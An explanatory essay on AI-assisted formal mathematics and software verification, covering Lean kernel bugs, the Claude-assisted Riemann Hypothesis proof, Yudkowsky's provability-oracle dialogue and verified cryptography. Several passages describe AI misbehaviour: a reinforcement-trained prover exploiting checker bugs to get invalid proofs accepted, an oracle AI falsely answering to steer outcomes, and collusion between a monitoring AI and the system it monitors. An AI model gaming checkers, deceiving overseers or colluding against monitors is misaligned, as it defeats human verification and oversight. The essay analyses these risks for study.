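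On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's code exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled one complicated family of types, so it did not refute the conjecture.

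Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers released a fix within about an hour, according to de Moura's August 1 postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug was not present in nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. But according to the release notes from Lean (2026), one proof can exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in another checker. Kumar demonstrated this with a flaw in nanoda that has since been fixed. Independent checkers therefore protect well against accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to trigger two different bugs, but less well against a system that deliberately looks for bugs. Reinforcement learning could produce such a system without anyone intending it, because training rewards any proof the kernel accepts.

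De Moura published a second postmortem on August 24, after a hunt for more kernel bugs, and Lean release notes list several other bugs the developers fixed. Some could be exploited only if malicious code was running in the same process as the checker, but others could still make the kernel accept an invalid proof exported to a separate file.

The kernel is also only one part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to establish the intended result. The trusted base includes the compiler, the hardware and the formal statement. In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that the fault was outside the kernel, in a basic function for extracting pieces of text. The company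 had found the fault while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, two of which come with mathematical proofs about themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the first, con-leche. Claude, Anthropic's general language model, wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that every accepted theorem can be read as a true statement about sets. A contradiction cannot be true, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one, provided that set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

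The condition about set theory is unavoidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume something from outside. The assurance is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, but that proof could mislead someone only if it depended on an undiscovered bug in the official kernel. Even with the extra assurance, con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

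The proof about con-leche does not cover the compiler that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. Because Lean and Rust have different compilers, the same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both checkers. Neither checker can verify that a formal statement matches what its author meant.

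### The Riemann Hypothesis proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that every point where it equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

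This matters because those zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge also claimed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a larger family of functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

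Alpöge had started serious work on October 6 and reached the general version on November 16, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote in his four-page note that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and he warned that his account of them "might make zero sense".

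Alpöge released no conventional proof with the note, only about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier, in his post about OpenAI's papers, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about such a library. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that the proof passed on all four.

The first test is whether the formal statement is really the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge had an advantage that many people with AI-written proofs lack. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude had a chance to make it easier to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement the year before, and experts in Lean and number theory had checked it.

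The code must also compile, which can be difficult when there are millions of lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled Alpöge's library and obtained the same exported proof.

Next, the theorem at the end of the library must be the same as the one in Mathlib, because someone could in principle give a different theorem the same name. Community members wrote a separate file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

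Finally, the proof has to be valid. Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious program might interfere with the checker. The reviewers therefore exported the proof as plain data and ran several checkers on it, including the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that con-leche took about three minutes to accept the proof and nanoda took about 28.

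*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no hidden gaps or assumptions. Claude had written most of con-leche as well as much of the proof, so con-leche's result alone might not satisfy someone who distrusts Claude, but the official kernel and nanoda do not have that problem.

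The library was far longer than necessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original. Rubinstein and his team checked the compact version with six kernels, and all six accepted it.

Alpöge had also caused some confusion by writing that a full written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. On November 23 he said this had been a joke and apologised, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The joke did not affect the checks, which used only the code. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by the end of November critics had raised some minor technical points but had not substantiated any fundamental error.

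The same article describes a less secure claim. On November 29, Axiom announced an extension of the method to further zeta functions. The Lean proof adds three axioms, each standing for a published theorem. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and adds only those three, but someone still has to check that each axiom matches its theorem.

Human understanding of the original proof lags well behind the machine checks. Michael Rubinstein has outlined the main argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very high powers but cannot be very large. These properties are in tension because, for example, a whole number divisible by 10⁵⁰ must be either zero or at least 10⁵⁰ in size.

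His fuller account, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and some simpler estimates, and reduces that inequality to thirteen claims. It does not fully prove any of these claims, so for now a reader has to rely on the Lean code for them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, but a valid formal proof is not enough to win the prize. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, and the institute waits at least two years before considering an award. Two other groups have produced full written versions of the argument, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work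 on both, and by the end of November people had not fully and independently reviewed either.

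## Would proofs on demand make AI safer?

A theorem prover could reduce the danger most directly by speeding up safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that even a very strong prover would hardly help. He made the argument in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps asking what could go wrong and what the answers would be for.

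### From any question to a single bit

Alice's first proposal is an Oracle, a very intelligent AI that answers questions and does nothing else. Bob compares it with a Genie, which acts in the world. He points out that "do nothing except answer questions" is itself a goal that is difficult to state formally, so the makers of an Oracle could get it wrong. The Oracle is also less useful than a Genie, unless people ask it how to build one, in which case it is just as useful and no easier to build safely.

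Alice then limits the AI's output to a few bits, enough to say which of two policies is better for getting humanity out of danger from AI. Bob objects that an AI with bad goals could choose the policy that leads to the future it prefers. People would have no way to check the answer.

So Alice restricts the AI to answers that a machine can check. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A proof checker then outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this system, called the provability oracle, might be safe.

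If the checker is sound, the AI cannot get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof, whatever its goals are. But it can still withhold a proof, so a 0 might mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that the AI did not want people to know the theorem is true. A commenter on the dialogue notes that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

The comments also compare the oracle to a good SAT solver and point out that repeated yes-or-no questions can extract a full solution. In the earlier meeting example, two attendance lists were possible, Ann with Cara or Ben alone. If we ask whether any valid list includes Ann, then whether any includes both Ann and Ben, and so on, three answers give us a complete list. Researchers could extract a proof, or a design that meets some formal condition, in the same way. That makes the oracle more useful, but it also gives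 the AI more influence. By falsely answering "no" to the question about Ann, it could ensure that we ended up with Ben.

Bob complains that the oracle is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

### The price of a restriction

Bob is looking for what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal achievement, a use of AI large enough to end the danger from other AIs, at least for a time. Bob's example is an AI that builds its own nanotechnology and uses it to protect people from other AIs that might become superintelligent.

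His reasoning amounts to comparing two products. Let p be the chance that a system works as intended and V the value if it does, with r for the restricted system and u for the unrestricted one. People should prefer the restricted system only if

pᵣ × Vᵣ > pᵤ × Vᵤ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working Genie would add 100 percentage points to humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe but has only a 10 percent chance of working. Multiplying the benefit by the chance of success gives 10 points. A provability oracle with a 90 percent chance of working would add only 5 points, which gives a product of 4.5. The Genie therefore scores higher, and the oracle would need to add more than 11 points to beat it.

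Bob also mentions an extreme case in which the restriction makes the system only 0.01 percent safer. The Genie's 10 percent chance would then rise to 10.001 percent, and the restricted system would be worth building only if it kept about 99.99 percent of the Genie's value.

But the example assumes that humanity has no chance without one of these systems. Otherwise a successful Genie would add fewer than 100 points, and a failed one would reduce humanity's chance. Suppose humanity's chance without either system is b percent, a failed Genie causes the catastrophe, and a failed oracle changes nothing. Building the Genie gives humanity a 10 percent chance, while building the oracle gives it a chance of b + 4.5 percent. The oracle is better whenever b is more than 5.5.

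Alice makes the same point without numbers when she says that her system is less useful if it works but much less dangerous if it fails. Much of her disagreement with Bob is therefore about how likely humanity is to survive without a pivotal achievement. Gambling on the Genie makes sense if that chance is 1 percent but is reckless if it is 60 percent.

### Alice's example comes true

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude answers Alice's question, or very nearly. (Lean's axioms are somewhat stronger than the Zermelo-Fraenkel ones, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

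Alice was right that machines could advance mathematics a great deal, and Bob agreed. The proof is consistent with his view that the oracle would put some fields decades ahead, but that research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did not depend on whether the Riemann Hypothesis was true.

We also learn little from the proof about how useful a restricted oracle would be, because Alpöge did not use one. According to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the proof came from "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased Anthropic model. The model's output was millions of lines of code rather than one bit. The checker was the only part of Alice's design that was tested, and it worked well. Mathematicians could confirm the theorem without trusting Claude or understanding the argument.

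Yudkowsky saw the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If so, the methods would be a concern even if a company had used them only to train a narrow prover.

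Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. It also describes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann Hypothesis turns the solar system into computing machinery. Claude found a proof without doing this, but that is only weak evidence against Bostrom's worry, which was about an agent powerful enough to rebuild the solar system.

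### Is proving the slow part?

Bob claims that the oracle is useless because most of the work of MIRI's safety researchers is thinking up theorems. He says they very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and have never been in that position for more than about a week at a time. If they had owned the oracle from the beginning, he says, their field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead.

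Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean to study the theory of agents. Their paper, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, is about programs that read each other's source code and then play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The work is relevant to safety because some proposals rely on one AI to criticise or monitor another, and they could fail if the two AIs colluded.

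One of the programs, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. The reason is Löb's theorem, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies to a similar program. Suppose a formal system can prove that if some statement S has a proof, then S is true. Then, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove S itself.

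Let S be the statement that both copies cooperate. If S has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The formal system can prove this implication, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, it can also prove S. Both copies find that proof and cooperate.

CupodBot does the reverse of DupocBot: it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed the outcome of a game between the two as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it, for their own proof system, by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. The swap turns each program into the other and every valid proof into a valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. If DupocBot cooperated, it would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and because the system proves only true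 statements, both would cooperate. So DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

This problem stayed open for about four years, far longer than Bob's seven days. But Critch and colleagues had not fully specified their proof system, so someone had to choose one before a machine could work on the question. Once Duclaux and colleagues had done so, they had a precise statement to prove for every pair of programs. According to *Math for AI safety*, they now have an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs. They also refuted an example in the 2022 paper.

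The part of Duclaux and colleagues' work most directly relevant to safety began with a new definition. Real AI systems rarely see each other's full code, so the researchers defined a version of the game in which each program has only partial information about its opponent. In their experiments, more information led to more cooperation, which here represents collusion. They conclude that developers may need to control how much AI systems can learn about one another. A theorem prover could not have helped with this work until someone had thought of the definition.

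*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) answers a question that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy posed about predicting sequences. The question concerns two ways to describe a long string of letters briefly. One interleaves shorter strings, so that abc and ABC become aAbBcC. The other copies letters from evenly spaced positions to later ones.

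Kosoy's fast method for predicting the next letter of a string makes few mistakes if the string's copying description is short. She wanted a similar guarantee for strings with a short interleaving description, so she needed to know how much longer the copying description could be. She proved that, for a string of n letters, the ratio of the copying description's length to the interleaving description's length grows no faster than n^(1/3), and asked whether this was the best possible bound. Mayer's paper proves that the correct exponent is 1/4. For a string of a million letters, this lowers the bound on the ratio from about 450 to about 63. The 1/4 exponent also means that comparing the two lengths cannot give Kosoy's method the guarantee she wanted.

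AI agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI found the proofs, wrote the Lean code and reviewed each other's work. Mayer chose the questions, which were already precise, and checked the main definitions.

A provability oracle would have been less helpful than these agents. It could have told Mayer that 1/3 was not the best exponent, but not that 1/4 was, unless he had thought to ask about 1/4. He could have asked about one exponent after another, halving the interval from 0 to 1/3 each time. After ten halvings the range would be about 0.0003 wide, and he might then have guessed 1/4.

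Mayer presents the paper as work on prediction, not safety, so any benefit for safety would be indirect. Still, the two papers suggest that Bob underestimated how often researchers have a precise question they cannot answer. Two papers are too few to show how much faster the field could go, and in both, people still had to choose the questions.

If proofs become easy to produce, researchers may also end up with more results than they can understand. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's advice that his field should put less emphasis on generating proofs and more on digesting them. Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann Hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Such gaps in understanding could be a serious problem in safety research, because engineers will want to modify any design that comes with a proof. If they don't understand why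 the proof works, they will find it hard to tell which changes are safe.

### Can modest contributions add up?

When Alice says that the oracle would advance mathematics in general, Bob replies that people often say this sort of thing about favourite projects that aren't pivotal. Arbital's notes at the end of the dialogue advise anyone who proposes a restricted AI to say exactly how they would use it to save the world. The details will often show that the plan isn't very safe or isn't very useful.

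This is good advice for somebody who claims to have a plan for ending the danger, but asr asked only what would reduce it, and a contribution can do that without being pivotal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent and that each of twenty improvements removes 3 percent of the remaining risk. Together they reduce the risk to about 16 percent.

The calculation assumes that each improvement reaches the systems that cause the risk. If most of the danger comes from one careless laboratory that ignores all twenty improvements, the risk barely changes. Bob's demand for something pivotal makes more sense in that case.

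Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, make a modest case for mathematical tools. They use "oracle" to mean both a superintelligent AI that only answers questions and a component that a larger AI consults on one subject. Most of their paper is about components for mathematics, and the examples they had in 2017 were computer algebra systems, such as Maple and Mathematica, which manipulate formulas.

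Sarma and Hay expected such components to be useful in building more general AI. They worried that errors in the components could cause accidents, or that a larger AI could exploit the errors to manipulate its users. One kind of error comes from simplifying an equation before solving it. The equation (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 simplifies to x − 1 = 0, which gives x = 1, but at x = 1 the left side of the original equation is 0/0, which has no value. Another kind comes from applying a general formula to a special case it doesn't cover. The integral of xⁿ is xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), except when n = −1, where this formula divides by zero and the correct answer is ln x.

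Theorem provers avoid such errors but were poor at simplifying expressions, so Sarma and Hay proposed combining the two kinds of software. They describe a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither Isabelle nor Maple could have completed alone. Isabelle, the prover, set up the induction, and Maple expanded (n + 1)⁵.

A combination like this is only as reliable as its weaker part, so if Isabelle accepts Maple's answers without checking them, one mistake in the algebra can invalidate the proof. Engineers could rebuild the algebra system inside the prover, which would then prove each simplification correct, but existing algebra systems took hundreds of person-years to build. Sarma and Hay suggest an easier option, which is to mark every step that relies on computer algebra and give a rough estimate of how far to trust it.

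Sarma and Hay describe these projects as "concrete and achievable goals", not a bold new agenda. Some of what they expected has happened. General models now use Lean much as Sarma and Hay imagined a larger AI using a mathematical oracle, and the kernel bugs found in 2026 could have misled such a model or its users. It is less clear how much danger better components would remove, because an AI that could manipulate people through an obscure error in algebra software would probably have easier ways to manipulate them.

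### Letting the machine choose the theorem

If thinking up theorems is the slow part, a machine could help with that too. Alice suggests that it might show researchers the form of a "tiling agent", an agent that can build successors with the same goals. Bob says this would make him very worried. A machine that proposes a framework for AI and a theorem about it has many ways to influence what people build.

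For example, the design might be vulnerable to Pascal's Mugging, a problem in decision theory. A stranger threatens to kill 10¹⁵ people unless the agent obeys. The agent thinks the chance that the threat is real is only one in a trillion, but the expected loss is still 1,000 lives, so it obeys. A proof that this agent never changes its goals could be correct and pass the proof checker, even though anyone could control the agent with a large enough threat.

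The checker also cannot detect whether the machine chose one true theorem over another for a bad reason. The provability oracle outputs only one bit, while choosing one theorem from a million takes about twenty. Writing out a complete design takes thousands of bits, which leaves far more room for a harmful choice.

How much this matters depends on what the machine proposes and how people use its proposals. Gemini already proposes statements for AlphaProof to prove, but only as practice, and nobody designs an AI around them. The agents in Mayer's project devised their own constructions, but used them to answer a question that a person had chosen. Researchers could adopt this arrangement more widely by choosing the final theorem themselves and letting the machine propose only the steps towards it.

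That would remove much of the danger Bob describes, but it would not provide new concepts, which he thinks the field needs most. Researchers could also accept a machine's concepts and study them until they understood why the concepts worked. Progress could then go only as fast as people understand new ideas, and they might still miss a subtle trick.

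## Proving that software is secure

Of the five advances on asr's 2011 list, only robust tools for proving security properties of complex programs got any support in the comments. Such tools already existed, but they took so much expert labour that few people used them. In *Formally verifying zlib*, Cuoq (2012) wrote that formal verification was "not yet the big deal that it could be". He was responding to the computer scientist John Regehr, who had said he would happily install a proved-correct version of gzip, a common compression program, if it was respectably fast. Cuoq began verifying zlib, a C library that many other programs use for the same kind of compression. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean in early 2026.

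### From a specification to a checked proof

A simple compression program might replace each run of a repeated letter with a count and the letter, so aaaabb becomes 4a2b. A second program turns 4a2b back into aaaabb.

The work starts with a specification. Here it could be that decompress(compress(x)) = x for every text x.

The next requirement is a model, a mathematical description of what the code does. A program written in Lean can serve as its own model. If the program is in C or Rust, a tool has to translate it, and a mistake in the translation could result in a proof about a slightly different program.

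Someone then has to find the proof. Suppose a text consists of n copies of the letter c followed by a remainder r. The compressor writes n and c, then compresses r. The decompressor reads n and c, writes n copies of c, then decompresses the rest. So if the programs work on r, they also work on the whole text. They work on an empty text, and r is always shorter than the text it came from, so by induction they work on every text.

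Now suppose the compressor stores each count in one byte, which holds numbers only up to 255. It would store a run of 300 letters as 44, because the count wraps round to 0 after 255, and 256 letters would disappear. A tester might never try such a long run. But nobody could complete the proof, because for long runs the n that the decompressor reads would differ from the run's actual length. The programmer would have to split long runs or limit the theorem to texts without them.

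Finally, Lean's kernel checks the proof. The result still depends on the rest of the trusted base, which now includes any translation tool. The specification in this example is weak, since a "compressor" that returned every text unchanged would also satisfy it.

### What Claude proved about zlib

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, gave Claude the zlib library with very little guidance. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude first wrote a plain, readable version in Lean, which passed the original library's tests. Claude then stated and proved the main properties of that version. The last step, still unfinished in February, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one. The proof was 32,000 lines long and the conversion took about a week, according to a conference page from AI Engineer (2026).

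The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, at every compression level, if the data is smaller than one gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes). The limit comes from Claude's proof, not from the zlib format. The proof used "fuel", a counter that goes down at each step so that Lean can tell a calculation will end, and Claude chose a limit that guaranteed enough fuel. In a later version of the theorem, in a talk on Lean's website, whoever calls the program sets the maximum size.

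De Moura acknowledges that zlib is easier to verify than most software. It does one thing at a time and has a clear published specification, unlike a database or a system spread over many computers. Like the specification of the simple program above, the theorem would hold even for a zlib that never made anything smaller, so the tests are an important part of the evidence that Claude's version follows the real format. The theorem also covers only compressed data that the library itself produced, whereas an attacker would send a damaged or specially constructed file.

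### Two flaws outside the proof

In April, a programmer tested the library on that kind of input. According to kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, he removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, then told the agent to attack it. The agent mainly used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of odd inputs to find ones that made it fail. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but it had found two flaws elsewhere.

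One bug was in the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file states the size of its contents, and the library tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the figure with the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could crash it.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. But this sum wraps round at 2⁶⁴, just as the one-byte count wrapped round at 256. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes but lets the program write far more, overwriting whatever is stored next to those bytes. Attackers often use this kind of error, a buffer overflow, to take control of a program.

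Proving a theorem about the archive code could have prevented the crash. The runtime flaw is more worrying, because every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works, and this flaw affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

The library's own code may have been free of memory errors because it is written in Lean, which normally stops programs from writing outside their own memory even if nobody has proved theorems about them. An unproved Lean version might have done just as well. The original zlib is written in C, which has no such protection. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, 2026) reports that an audit found a buffer overflow, an infinite loop and other flaws in it. Rewriting old C code in a safer language would remove many security flaws even without proofs.

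### What a verified line of code used to cost

The best-known program verified before the AI provers is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core that controls what memory and devices other programs can use. (This kind of kernel is unrelated to Lean's.) In 2009, Gerwin Klein and his colleagues reported a proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, or about four working hours per line of code. Later proofs showed that a program running on seL4 cannot change memory without permission, which is very close to asr's example of a program that cannot tamper with its operating system.

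DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried this approach on vehicles in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. One of them was Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to keep parts of its software separate. In a 2015 exercise, hackers who already controlled one part could not break out of it to take over the aircraft. Most of the software on board had no proof of correctness. The engineers had verified the separation between the parts, which took much less work than verifying all the software.

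### What AI provers have changed

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes in detail which parts of the work AI can now do. The researchers, who work for the company Runtime Verification, were checking cryptographic code written in Rust. One function in this code sets the step size for each round of a calculation. It returns the distance left to go or a maximum step size, whichever is smaller.

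A tool translated the function into Lean. Aleph, an AI prover, then proved that the result never exceeds the maximum, essentially by considering two cases. If the remaining distance is smaller than the maximum, the function returns that distance. Otherwise it returns the maximum.

A person could also prove this easily. Aleph proved two of the six theorems that Klaus and her colleagues had stated about the function, and the other four were still unproven when the team published in May. They found AI provers reliable for splitting problems into cases and for simple arithmetic, but people still had to choose the specifications and find loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time the loop repeats. When the translation tool could not translate one production function, the team wrote a simpler version that they consider equivalent and verified that instead.

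Microsoft has gone further with SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and its Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, its engineers write new algorithms in ordinary Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates them into Lean. The specification follows the official standard almost line by line, so a cryptographer can compare the two. The specification also runs as a program, and the team tests it on the standard's official test cases. AI agents write many of the proofs, and people review the specifications and the main theorems.

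The first release has complete proofs for two algorithms already in test versions of Windows. SHA-3 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. Microsoft does not give the cost, but Son Ho, who works on the project, has said that "we are verifying code faster than we can write it".

Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains, with help from Claude. According to the talk on Lean's website, the work took 27 working days, and he estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI. By that estimate, AI made the work four or five times faster, though it is only one expert's estimate. If the same speedup applied to seL4, verification would take about one hour per line instead of four.

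Signal Shot, a much larger project, aims to verify both the design of the Signal messaging app's encryption and the Rust code that implements it. The partners are Signal, the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Max Tegmark, one of the researchers on the pruning experiments, is involved with the foundation. The Lean FRO has had to build new proof tools because its older methods would be too slow for something as large as Signal. If the project succeeds, it will be better evidence than zlib that AI can verify the software people rely on.

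Cryptography is a favourable case for proof, though, because public standards already define what the code should compute. For most software, such as a hospital's booking system, nobody has written down exactly what counts as correct.

### The dispute over libcrux

Some code reputed to be verified has had serious flaws. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library, and has verified many parts of it. Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, reported new flaws in Cryspen's libraries in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). The firm also complained that libcrux had silently computed wrong results on some machines in late 2025, and that Cryspen had fixed the bug without telling the public.

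Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He admits that he introduced the 2025 bug himself, in unverified fallback code that did not run on the machines he used for testing. He argues that bugs are usually in the unverified code, and cites HACL*, an older verified library that he worked on and that Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years the team twice found errors in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code. Of libcrux, he writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

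Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one false statement in a proof. "CE Labs" is the firm's name for Cryspen.

One of the specification errors involves rounding. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add half of N, divide, and drop any fraction. One step of ML-KEM divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Another step divides by a power of two. When it divides by 2, it should add 1, but Cryspen's specification added 1,664 there too, so an input of 0 gave 832 instead of 0.

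The Rust code had the right number, so it disagreed with the specification, and nobody could have completed a valid proof that the two matched. The error survived for well over a year because the project's default settings accepted that part of the proof without checking it. The same settings also let through the false statement that certain numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, are never larger than 1. Meanwhile, according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's documentation listed the files in question as fully verified.

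Bhargavan's claim may still be true if "verified code" means only the Rust code that runs, because Symbolic Software agrees that the Rust was right where the two specifications were wrong. But readers of the documentation would have believed in proofs that no machine had checked. That seems more serious than a few bugs in code that nobody had claimed to verify.

Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later counted more flaws, listing thirteen in *Verification Theatre* (2026). Nine were in unverified code, which fits Bhargavan's account of where bugs usually are, and one of those nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented their proofs and whether they checked them automatically. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports gaps between Rust programs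 and the models that Cryspen's translation tool, hax, makes of them. Klaus and her colleagues also used hax, but only on simple functions for which they considered it reliable.

The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account, rejected its fixes and then adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient while the company investigates. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

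### AI that finds flaws

AI is making proofs easier to produce, but it is also making unverified software riskier to use. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers using its GPT-5.6 Sol model had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), PHP's developers had known about the underlying fault since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Researchers at the security company Calif began looking on July 30 and found an exploitable flaw on August 11, and fixing the problem took about two months.

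Another company, Wiz, found a flaw in PHP by accident. UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which summarises a report in TIME, says a Wiz researcher asked an AI agent whether a known weakness in one website system also affected another. After eight hours, the agent replied that it did not, but that PHP itself had a problem.

Attacks began within hours of the announcement. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions later, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. It is unclear how many succeeded. The PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attacks, but Amazon said attackers were broadly exploiting the flaw.

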